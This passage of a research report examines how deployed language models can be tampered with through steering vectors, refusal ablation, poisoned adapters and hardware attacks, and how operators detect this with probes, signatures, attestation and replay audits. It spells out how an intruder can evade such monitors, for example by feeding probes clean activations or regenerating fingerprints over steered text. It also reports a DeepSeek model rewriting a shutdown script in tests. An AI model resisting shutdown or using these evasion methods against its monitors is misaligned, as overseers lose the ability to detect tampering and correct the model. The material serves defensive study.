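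They expect data to be the larger obstacle. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable documents, whereas the computing for refusal ablation on an ordinary 70-billion-weight model costs less than $5. But data may get cheaper. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites evidence that even the answers of safeguarded models can help train another model in harmful capabilities. The paper aims to stop a released model from later learning a chosen capability, but that requires resisting an attacker's training, as TAR tried to do.

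Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, since someone with that much money could train an unprotected model instead. That is a sensible upper limit, but attackers usually have an alternative that takes far less money and effort. If a similar model trained on unfiltered data is free to download, or the missing documents are easy to find and paste into a prompt, making one model harder to retrain does little to stop them. A defense therefore succeeds if it makes the attack harder than the easiest other way to get the same help, without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

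The cost of tampering also has to deter the most willing attacker. If someone spends $50,000 restoring a capability and 1,000 people download the published weights, the attack has cost $50 per user. For refusals, no defence has yet come close to making both fine-tuning and ablation expensive enough to deter attackers. Filtering the training data comes closer for specialized knowledge, provided the attacker can't easily get the removed documents.

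These methods train a model to keep refusing harmful requests or to stay ignorant of a dangerous subject. They do not hinder an intruder in a hosted service who wants to bias the model's answers or make them worse, because neither change requires undoing that training. A shopping assistant that has started to favour one brand still refuses as much as before and is just as ignorant of the dangerous subject.

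## Can altered activations be detected from inside the model?

An operator who can't make a model immune to tampering may still be able to notice it before many users have received altered answers. If an intruder adds a steering vector at one layer, every later layer computes from the altered numbers, so the activations contain evidence of the change. An operator could look for this evidence by asking the model whether someone has altered its activations, with or without first training it to answer. The operator could also run a probe, a small separate classifier that scores the model's activations.

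### Asking an untrained model

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their own activations without being trained to do so. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt asking it to talk about the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The test prompt explained that someone might inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly.

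Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20 percent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the models answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result.

These conditions were favourable because the prompt told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Random vectors were also harder to notice. The model reported only 9 of 100, even when they were as long as a word vector injected at four times the usual strength.

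An intruder may also be able to change what a model reports about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for that word into the activations preceding it, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

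Smaller open models do worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and asked each whether its computation had changed. The largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the models, gave an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A "yes" from a small model may also be weak evidence that it detected a change. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections also pushed Llama-3.1-8B toward "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

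Models may detect more altered activations than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that refusal ablation in Gemma 3 27B raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. Ablation may have helped because training to refuse also teaches models to deny having internal states. Training a single bias vector increased detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

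### Training a model to notice

The most detailed test of training models to detect altered activations is Rivera and Africa's *Steering Awareness* (2025). They fine-tuned seven open models using vectors for 500 concepts. They added each vector about two thirds of the way through the model, at the last token of a prompt such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

Half of the detection examples trained the model to report the injection and name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained random noise or no injection, and trained the model to report nothing. Rivera and Africa added an equal number of ordinary instruction examples to preserve the model's other abilities, then tested the model on 121 new concepts.

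The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether steering could make the model give a chosen wrong answer:

| Model | Injections detected, before → after training | Concept named after training | Chosen wrong answer given, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% → 94.8% | 70.8% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
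| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% → 86.9% | 68.5% | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm on the 125 clean trials in the main test, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be about 2.4 percent. When Rivera and Africa varied which token received the injection, the Gemma model raised false alarms on 4 to 6 percent of clean inputs.

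Weak injections mostly went unnoticed. On Gemma, detection rose from zero at strength 0.5 to 56 percent at strength 1 and 94 percent at strength 2. Rivera and Africa explain this jump with a standard model of signal detection. Let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes how ordinary activations vary between prompts. The best possible detector for a known vector v, added with strength α, then separates altered activations from clean ones by

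α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

standard deviations. If activations vary equally in every direction, this is α times the length of v, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at 3.09 standard deviations above the clean average, which gives 0.1 percent false alarms. It will catch a push of one standard deviation about 2 percent of the time, and a push of five about 97 percent of the time. An attacker therefore wants the weakest push that works. Since effective steering vectors tend to be much longer than natural changes in activations, this gives the defender some advantage.

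### What the training leaves out

The trained Gemma model recognised directions similar to its training vectors rather than tampering in general. Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors using several other methods and scaled them to the same length. The model detected 64 to 96 percent of the vectors whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or higher, but only 1 to 9 percent of those from methods that produced similarities below 0.3.

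The model also ignored 94 percent of random vectors. Rivera and Africa count this as correct because a random vector carries no concept and they had trained the model to ignore noise. For detecting tampering, however, each ignored vector is a miss, since random vectors can make models comply with harmful requests.

Ferrara trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to do the opposite and report random directions that replaced the activations of the first three tokens. It detected all 100 new random directions and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. A model can evidently learn to report either kind of change, but the defender has to choose the training examples before knowing what an attacker will inject.

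Detection training can also reduce a model's abilities. Gemma's MMLU score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 percent, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Applying the adapter at 70 percent strength restored the scores to 67.0 and 66.5 percent, but lowered the detection rate to 77 percent. The Qwen models lost less ability.

### Noticing a push without resisting it

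Rivera and Africa found that training models to detect steering made them more susceptible to it. They built vectors that push a model toward a plausible wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. As the table shows, all five models tested gave the chosen wrong answer more often after detection training.

Part of this increase comes from the trained models staying coherent, presumably because they had been trained to answer with a vector present. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the chosen wrong answer. An operator would probably prefer an incoherent answer to a clear wrong one, because users can recognise incoherence as a failure.

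The trained model was also less safe without steering. Qwen 32B complied with 1 percent of harmful requests before detection training and 23 percent after. Under the strongest steering toward compliance, the figures were 19 and 55 percent. Since 22 points of that 36-point gap existed without steering, the fine-tuning itself probably caused most of it. The injected vector also still affects the answer whether or not the model can report it, because the training did not reward the model for cancelling the vector's effect.

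### Reading the activations with a probe

A probe avoids these side effects because it doesn't change the model's weights, and it takes little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Developers can train a probe to check for tampering in the same way, using examples of altered and unaltered activations.

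Ferrara trained such probes on two of the models that couldn't report changes when asked. At the altered layer, a linear probe classified 95.8 percent of held-out activations correctly on Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 percent on Mistral-7B. At the later layers tested, it made no errors on 48 examples. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the change that the models fail to report. But Ferrara trained and tested each probe on the same kind of change.

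*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) tested a monitor that combines the two approaches. The monitor is a small adapter that switches on only after the model has finished its response, then answers a question about the stored results of the model's computation. Because the unmodified model writes the response, this design should avoid the loss of ability and safety that Rivera and Africa found.

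Oldfield and colleagues took one fixed random vector and, at random, either added it to the activations of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it. The monitors learned to tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted, although the text contained no clue. This shows that a monitor can read information that exists only in the activations, but not that it can detect an attack. Every trial altered the activations with the same vector, so the monitors never had to distinguish altered activations from clean ones or recognise an unfamiliar vector.

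The main experiments covered ordinary misbehaviour, such as changing an answer to agree with a user's hint. Monitors trained on the original activations scored at most 0.014 AUROC higher than the best monitors trained on activations from a modified replay of the conversation. The original activations matter much more for detecting tampering, because a replay on an unaltered model wouldn't contain the injected vector.

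When an attacker has changed the weights, the altered model's activations may look normal to a probe trained on that same model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model's activations with those of a public model that the tester assumes is clean. The method trains on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and needs no example of the backdoor's trigger. The larger evaluation set should include some prompts that resemble the trigger.

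### How many alerts would be real?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if tampering is rare. Suppose an intruder alters one request in 10,000, and the detector catches 95 percent of altered requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of clean ones. In a million requests:

| | Altered | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alerts | 95 | about 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Only 95 of about 1,095 alerts are real, or 8.7 percent. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

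These studies also measure the false-alarm rate least precisely. A tester needs about 3,000 clean trials without an alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Lindsey's 100 trials and Rivera and Africa's 125 are far too few. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, reports false alarms in 0.3 percent of 972 trials without an injection. At that rate, a million clean requests would produce 3,000 false alerts.

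Companies have reached lower false-alarm rates when looking for misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. If one in 10,000 requests were altered, and a tamper detector caught 95 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, about 16 percent of its alerts would be real.

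A second check can help a great deal if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In the example above, one that dismissed 99 percent of the false alerts and kept 95 percent of the real ones would leave about 100 alerts, 90 of them real.

The operator can also monitor the total number of alerts. A clean service would produce about 1,000 alerts per million requests, with a standard deviation of about 32, so 95 extra alerts would put the total about three standard deviations above the mean. This works only if the false-alarm rate is stable. If customers started asking different questions and the rate drifted from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, the roughly 100 extra alerts would look the same as the attack. An intruder who altered every answer would be much easier to detect.

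Attackers who adapt to a known detector evade it more often than the attackers it was tested on. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6 percent of ordinary short cyberattack requests, but 42.5 percent of those that a language model had rewritten to disguise them.

### When the intruder can reach the detector

Detectors inside the model are most useful when the attacker can't control the serving process. For example, the attacker might supply a poisoned adapter, in which case a detector could supplement a scan of the adapter before loading. The attacker might also tamper with attention results stored on a separate cache server like LMCache's.

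*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested something close to the cache case, whether models can detect an injection after the steering has stopped and only the stored results still carry it. Rivera and Africa report that it found internal signs of detection that the models' final layers suppress. A probe that reads earlier layers might therefore detect an injection that the model's answer doesn't mention, though the experiment is still far from a test on a maliciously altered cache.

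An intruder who controls the serving process may also alter or disable a detector that runs inside it. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for the vLLM engine that can both read and change activations. The intruder could feed saved clean activations to a probe, replace the probe's score, or stop steering whenever the operator asks the model about injections.

The intruder may not need to tamper with the probe. If the probe reads layer 20 and the intruder adds a vector at layer 25, the probe's readings for the current token don't change. The added vector can affect layer 20 on later tokens only by changing the text the model writes, which is then fed back in as input. Reading the last layer instead avoids this problem, but the probe still relies on the compromised process to report the activations correctly. To detect this kind of intruder, the operator needs a check that runs on a separate,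 trusted machine.

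## Can anyone check that the right model is running?

An integrity check tests whether the model and software that ran were the intended ones. To catch an intruder inside the serving process, the check must rely on something the intruder can't change, such as a cryptographic key, a secure chip or a second machine.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check compares the stored model's hash with the hash it should have. A hash is a short number that depends on every bit of a file. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under a standard function such as SHA-256, so a model with even one flipped bit fails the check. A server can hash a 16-gigabyte model in well under a minute.

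Someone who replaces a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. To make this detectable, the publisher can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. The format lists a hash for every file in the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer, and one signature covers the whole list. The check therefore fails even if an attacker changes only a listed configuration file.

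Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In a July episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac says that the model-sharing site Kaggle has begun signing models on upload. He describes automatic signature checks by frameworks such as PyTorch as a future step, so for now operators have to run the checks themselves. Many operators also quantize a model or merge an adapter into it after downloading it. The changed files no longer match the publisher's signature, so the operator has to sign its own version.

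As with the certified steering vectors, a valid signature doesn't show that a model is harmless. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a saved checkpoint in another intern's training run. A publisher could sign the resulting model without knowing about the sabotage.

The file check also can't detect changes in memory after the model loads. Error correction would have repaired the bit flips that Lin and colleagues produced on an Nvidia A6000. However, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that defeats error correction on the same card. An operator can catch such flips by periodically hashing the weights in the card's memory. Like a probe, this check doesn't help against an intruder who controls the process that runs it.

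### What secure hardware can attest

Attestation lets a remote customer check which software a machine has loaded, and it relies on a trusted execution environment like the one NEAR AI used. When the environment starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends attestation to graphics processors (GPUs). The main processor and the GPU each supply a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after both reports pass verification.

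The measurement covers the software as it was at launch. It covers the weights only if that software checks their hash when loading them, and it doesn't change if someone later exploits a flaw in the software. NEAR AI's attacker got in through SGLang, which was part of the expected software, so a launch measurement would presumably have looked correct throughout the attack.

The protection slows many workloads only slightly. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) cites results showing that compute-heavy inference on Nvidia's Hopper chips runs at close to normal speed, while work that moves a lot of data slows down more. It also identifies a gap in the newer Blackwell systems where customers share a network of GPUs. A customer can verify the state of its GPUs, but not the program that manages the network or the routing tables that program sets up.

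Sources disagree about whether newer GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as an improvement in the Blackwell B100 over the Hopper H100. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights are unencrypted in both generations and protected only by access controls. Encryption would matter mainly against an attacker who can open the chip package and probe the memory inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) excludes this kind of attack from its security analysis of Nvidia's system.

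### Cheap attacks on the hardware

Physical attacks on the main processor's memory have become much cheaper. In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. The setup costs under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work put the cost at about $170,000. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so the attacker can build a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to work out secrets.

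Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false reports about any software. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran a language-model application without hardware protection. Intel (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections, and AMD plans no fix.

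TEE.fail only reads memory, but a newer attack also changes it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer costing under $200 that silently discards some of the processor's writes. The old encrypted data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as current. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to read and change protected memory and to overwrite the launch measurement, so a machine they controlled could pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs brief physical access and prior control of the server's software.

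A customer can also check a genuine server and then send data to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar that tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's attestation while the customer encrypted data for a malicious machine. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

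Attestation is therefore more useful against remote intruders, who can't touch the memory modules, than against a dishonest operator or someone working in the data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept only particular processors or try to verify that a processor is in a secure location.

### Rerunning requests on a trusted machine

The operator can also check the model's answers instead of the machine that produced them, by rerunning a sample of requests on a separate machine with a clean copy of the model and comparing the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a service where an attacker controls the main server. The second machine doesn't have to serve customers quickly, so it can run simpler and better isolated software.

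Such checks would also find accidental faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went undetected for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Rerunning a request takes less computing time than answering it. The service has to produce tokens one at a time, but the verifier already has the finished answer and can process all its tokens in parallel, with 3 to 5 times the throughput. At each position, the verifier computes what the clean model would do after the tokens the service actually produced, so small differences, such as one different word, don't accumulate.

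Even rerunning the right model on the same input gives slightly different numbers, because computers round after each step and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In a real system, the order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the server is processing at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers.

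An operator can avoid most rounding differences by using the same hardware on both machines and software that always adds numbers in the same order. It can then require an exact match, though this setup is usually slower. A checker whose hardware differs from the service's needs a way to tell rounding differences from tampering.

### Comparing the tokens

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, makes the comparison with the answer's tokens alone. The model gives each possible next token a score ℓ. Many inference engines then add random noise g, scaled by the temperature T, and choose the token with the highest total:

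z = ℓ + Tg

The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later random values. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise and calculate the gap

δ = z(verifier's choice) − z(service's choice)

Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.31 for "tea", 9.29 for "coffee" and 4.10 for "cola". If the service wrote "coffee", the gap of 0.02 could come from rounding, but the gap of 5.21 for "cola" is too large for that. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

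In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the service ran the model as specified. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, here restricted to false-alarm rates of at most 1 percent. Detecting a subtler change, storing only the attention cache at lower precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

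The method worked less well on the 30-billion-weight Qwen model when the honest comparison runs came from different types of GPU, and its standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. It could reliably detect the change when the service and the verifier used matching hardware, which an operator can arrange more easily than a customer can.

### Comparing the activations

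Two other methods require the service to send a fingerprint of its activations with each answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer as a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full vectors of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

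Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix that both sides know. This produces a much shorter vector, 2 to 32 numbers long in their main tests, and roughly preserves the distances between vectors. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens. It needs so few tokens because the activations differ even when both models output the same token.

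Neither project tested steering. Besides the lower precisions, Karvonen and colleagues tested a wrong seed, a wrong temperature and a bug that occasionally chose tokens at random. A steering vector strong enough to change an answer would probably be easier to detect than 4-bit weights, because effective vectors are so long and the rerun wouldn't contain them. Nobody has confirmed this with these methods, and weak steering that changes only close choices could be much harder to detect.

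### Changes that preserve the fingerprint

*TensorCommitments* comes closest to testing deliberate tampering with activations. Its attacks add noise to weights or activations, or change the prompt, while keeping the last layer's largest activations almost the same. Suppose every activation that TOPLOC records is at least 5.0 and every other one is at most 4.0. If an attack moves each by no more than 0.4, the recorded ones are still at least 4.6 and the others at most 4.4, so the fingerprint lists the same positions with nearly the same values. Such small changes can still alter which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and their effects build up because each new word depends on the earlier ones.

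TOPLOC detected 82.59 percent of the attacks in this comparison, and the new method detected 96.02 percent. In the new method, the service first computes a short tag from the activations of all its layers and can't change the tag afterwards. The customer then chooses which layers to check. The service reveals some of the numbers in those layers, and the customer recomputes them from their inputs and the known weights.

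On a Llama-2 model with 13 billion weights, the tags and spot checks added 0.97 percent to inference time for the service and 0.12 percent for the customer, who didn't need a GPU. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation detected every attack but took 803 seconds to produce, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the tags and spot checks.

Partial checks miss some attacks, especially if the attacker knows which layers the customer will choose. When the customer always checked the most influential layers, such an attacker could avoid detection by putting every change elsewhere. But only 4 percent of those attacks changed the answer, because the unchecked layers had less influence on it. When the customer chose layers at random, fewer attacks escaped detection, but 10.6 percent both escaped and changed the answer.

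The noise resembles a random steering vector, but the experiments don't include a vector designed to push answers in a chosen direction. The developers of the competing method ran these experiments, and they designed the attacks partly around TOPLOC's weaknesses.

### Why a perfect match may prove little

An intruder who controls the server can defeat a fingerprint without such careful attacks. They can steer the model to write whatever they like, then run the clean model over the text and send the fingerprint from that run. The verifier also runs the clean model over the text, so the fingerprints match. The match shows that the clean model can process the text, but not that it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity."

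Fingerprints work better against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model to save money than against an intruder. To fake the fingerprint, the provider would have to run the expensive model as well, which removes the saving. An intruder isn't trying to save money and runs the extra computation on the victim's hardware. The second run can process all tokens in parallel, so it adds perhaps 20 to 33 percent to the cost of the answer.

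Token-DiFR closes this gap because it checks whether the clean model would have chosen each token with the given seed. It should also catch an intruder who edits the finished text or adds hidden instructions to the prompt, as long as the verifier has the original request and the answer the customer received. An attack that forces only one word and lets the clean model continue from there may barely change the average mismatch over a long answer, so the verifier should also look at the largest mismatch in each answer.

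The intruder must not be able to choose the seed. Even without steering, the Llama model in the earlier advertising attack mentioned Coca-Cola 27 percent of the time. If that were the chance for each question, an intruder who could try different seeds would need fewer than four attempts on average to get a genuine answer that mentions the brand, and every token of that answer would pass the check. The seed therefore has to come from the customer or from a trusted machine that receives requests before the model server does.

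Even with a fixed seed, the intruder can choose between tokens whose totals are nearly equal. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much stolen weight data a thief could hide in ordinary answers this way. On the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, their check left less than 0.5 percent of the capacity to hide data, so a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days. An intruder who wants to promote a brand has similarly little freedom, since few near-ties involve its name.

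### Customers without the weights

Replay requires the model's weights, so customers can use it to check open-weight models but not proprietary ones. They don't need the provider's help if they set the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise. But a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

Customers of proprietary models have to check which model is running from the text they receive. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while a Llama model favoured 53. Bruckner asked 165 models for random or favourite numbers, colours, animals and similar things in four languages, and used the distribution of each model's one-word answers as its fingerprint.

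To test the method, Bruckner compared samples from the same model with samples from different models. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of substitutes, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6 percent. A check with 240 queries costs between hundredths of a cent and a few cents.

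Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers offering the same model gave unusually different answers. Bruckner stresses that these differences can have harmless causes, such as a version update or quantization by the provider.

The test is better suited to detecting a substituted model than a tampered one. Fingerprint distances run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answers in common. The median distance was 0.140 between two samples from the same model, 0.227 between providers of the same model and 0.463 between different models. An edit that changes the fingerprint less than switching providers does would be hard to notice. Steering that acts only on shopping questions may not change it at all, because the model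 would still name the same numbers and colours.

The customer also needs a trusted source of the genuine model for comparison. If the only source is the service under suspicion, the customer can detect a change since an earlier test but can't tell whether the service was running the right model to begin with. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answers don't come directly from a single prediction.

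### How many requests to check

An operator can't afford to rerun every request, but a fairly small sample is enough if tampering is common. Suppose an intruder alters a fraction f of requests. A randomly chosen request is unaltered with probability 1 − f, so n independent choices include at least one altered request with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1 percent, 100 audits find at least one altered request 63 percent of the time, and 300 find one 95 percent of the time. For rare tampering, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/f audits:

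| Share of requests altered | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

In the earlier example, an intruder altered one in a thousand of a service's million daily answers and went unnoticed for 90 days. An operator that audits 1,000 answers a day would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the tampering within three days, after about 3,000 altered answers instead of 90,000.

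The formula assumes that every audit of an altered request exposes the change. If an audit exposes it only 80 percent of the time, f becomes 0.8f. When 1 percent of requests are altered, 300 audits then detect the change 91 percent of the time instead of 95. Audits can also raise false alarms. If 0.1 percent of clean requests fail the comparison, 300 audits of an honest service produce at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time. The operator can rerun the few flagged requests on hardware that matches the original server before shutting anything down.

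The attacker must also be unable to recognise an audit. An attacker can learn to recognise test prompts and answer them without tampering. Bruckner suggests rewording the prompts and mixing them with ordinary traffic, but hasn't tested whether rewording changes the fingerprints. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing which requests to audit after the service has answered them. The conference version of *DiFR* describes checking any logged request retroactively. The operator has to keep the logs outside the model server, or the attacker could replace an altered answer with a clean one before the audit.

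Random audits of the whole service can miss an attack on one customer. If the intruder alters only one request in a million, the operator must audit about 3 million requests for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If the altered requests make up 10 percent of one customer's traffic, that customer could have the same chance by auditing about 30 of its own requests. Operators can therefore improve their chances of detecting such an attack by setting a minimum number of audits for each customer.

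### What checking costs each side

| Check | Who can run it | Cost of checking | What an attacker needs to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Anyone with the files and a trusted hash or key | Under a minute for a small model | Access before signing or after loading |
| Attestation | Operators, and customers if the operator allows it | Secure hardware and some loss of speed | A flaw in the approved software, or physical access and under $1,000 of equipment |
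| Activation fingerprints | Anyone with the weights and the service's cooperation | A few bytes per token and a rerun | One extra run over the finished text |
| Replay with fixed seeds | Anyone with the weights, seeds and logs | A trusted machine and a rerun | Control of the seeds, logs or trusted machine |
| One-word questions | Any customer with a trusted reference | At most a few cents | An edit that leaves these answers unchanged |

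For an operator, replay with fixed seeds offers the most protection for its price. Auditing a request costs a third to a fifth as much as answering it, so auditing one in 1,000 adds 0.02 to 0.03 percent to the computing bill. The trusted machine is probably the larger expense, because it has to hold the whole model and needs its own security staff and access controls. An intruder whose credentials work on both machines could alter both copies of the model, and the comparison would show no difference.

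To avoid detection by replay, the intruder has to alter fewer answers, which also reduces the harm. Someone who alters 1 in 100 answers has a 5 percent chance of going undetected in 300 audits, but someone who alters 1 in 10,000 has a 97 percent chance. Replay therefore deters mass manipulation much more than an attack on a few chosen people.

Replay also depends on an untampered reference copy. If the operator installed a poisoned adapter before making that copy, the trusted machine will reproduce the backdoor and every token will match. Signatures help trace where the reference came from, but the operator still has to test the model's behaviour.

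Customers of a proprietary model can't do most of this themselves. Sharif states in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. Such a signature would only be as reliable as the machine holding the key, so customers would also need an auditor with access to the weights and logs.

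## What follows for decisions to release weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its customers can check for themselves what they are running, which customers of a proprietary service mostly can't do. People who want to alter the model can download the same weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes release as a gradient, from models that only the developer can use to models that anyone can download under various licences. A developer can usually restrict access again by closing accounts or shutting down a service, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

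### What a download leaves behind

Hosted models usually run behind guardrails, separate programs that screen requests and answers. These stay on the developer's servers when someone downloads the weights. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much protection is lost without them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, paid for the assessment. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings.

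Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biology. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. The shutdown figures should be read with some caution because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

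After a developer releases corrected weights, people can keep using the old file. Licence terms are also weak protection, because a criminal would ignore them. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's licences and terms of use cover the harms the company is worried about. But DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and the standard MIT text doesn't limit what people do with the software.

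### Harm compared with what already exists

How much harm a release does depends partly on what attackers already have. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what is already available. If H(S) is the expected harm when attackers can use a set of tools S, the marginal risk of a new model m is

H(S and m) − H(S)

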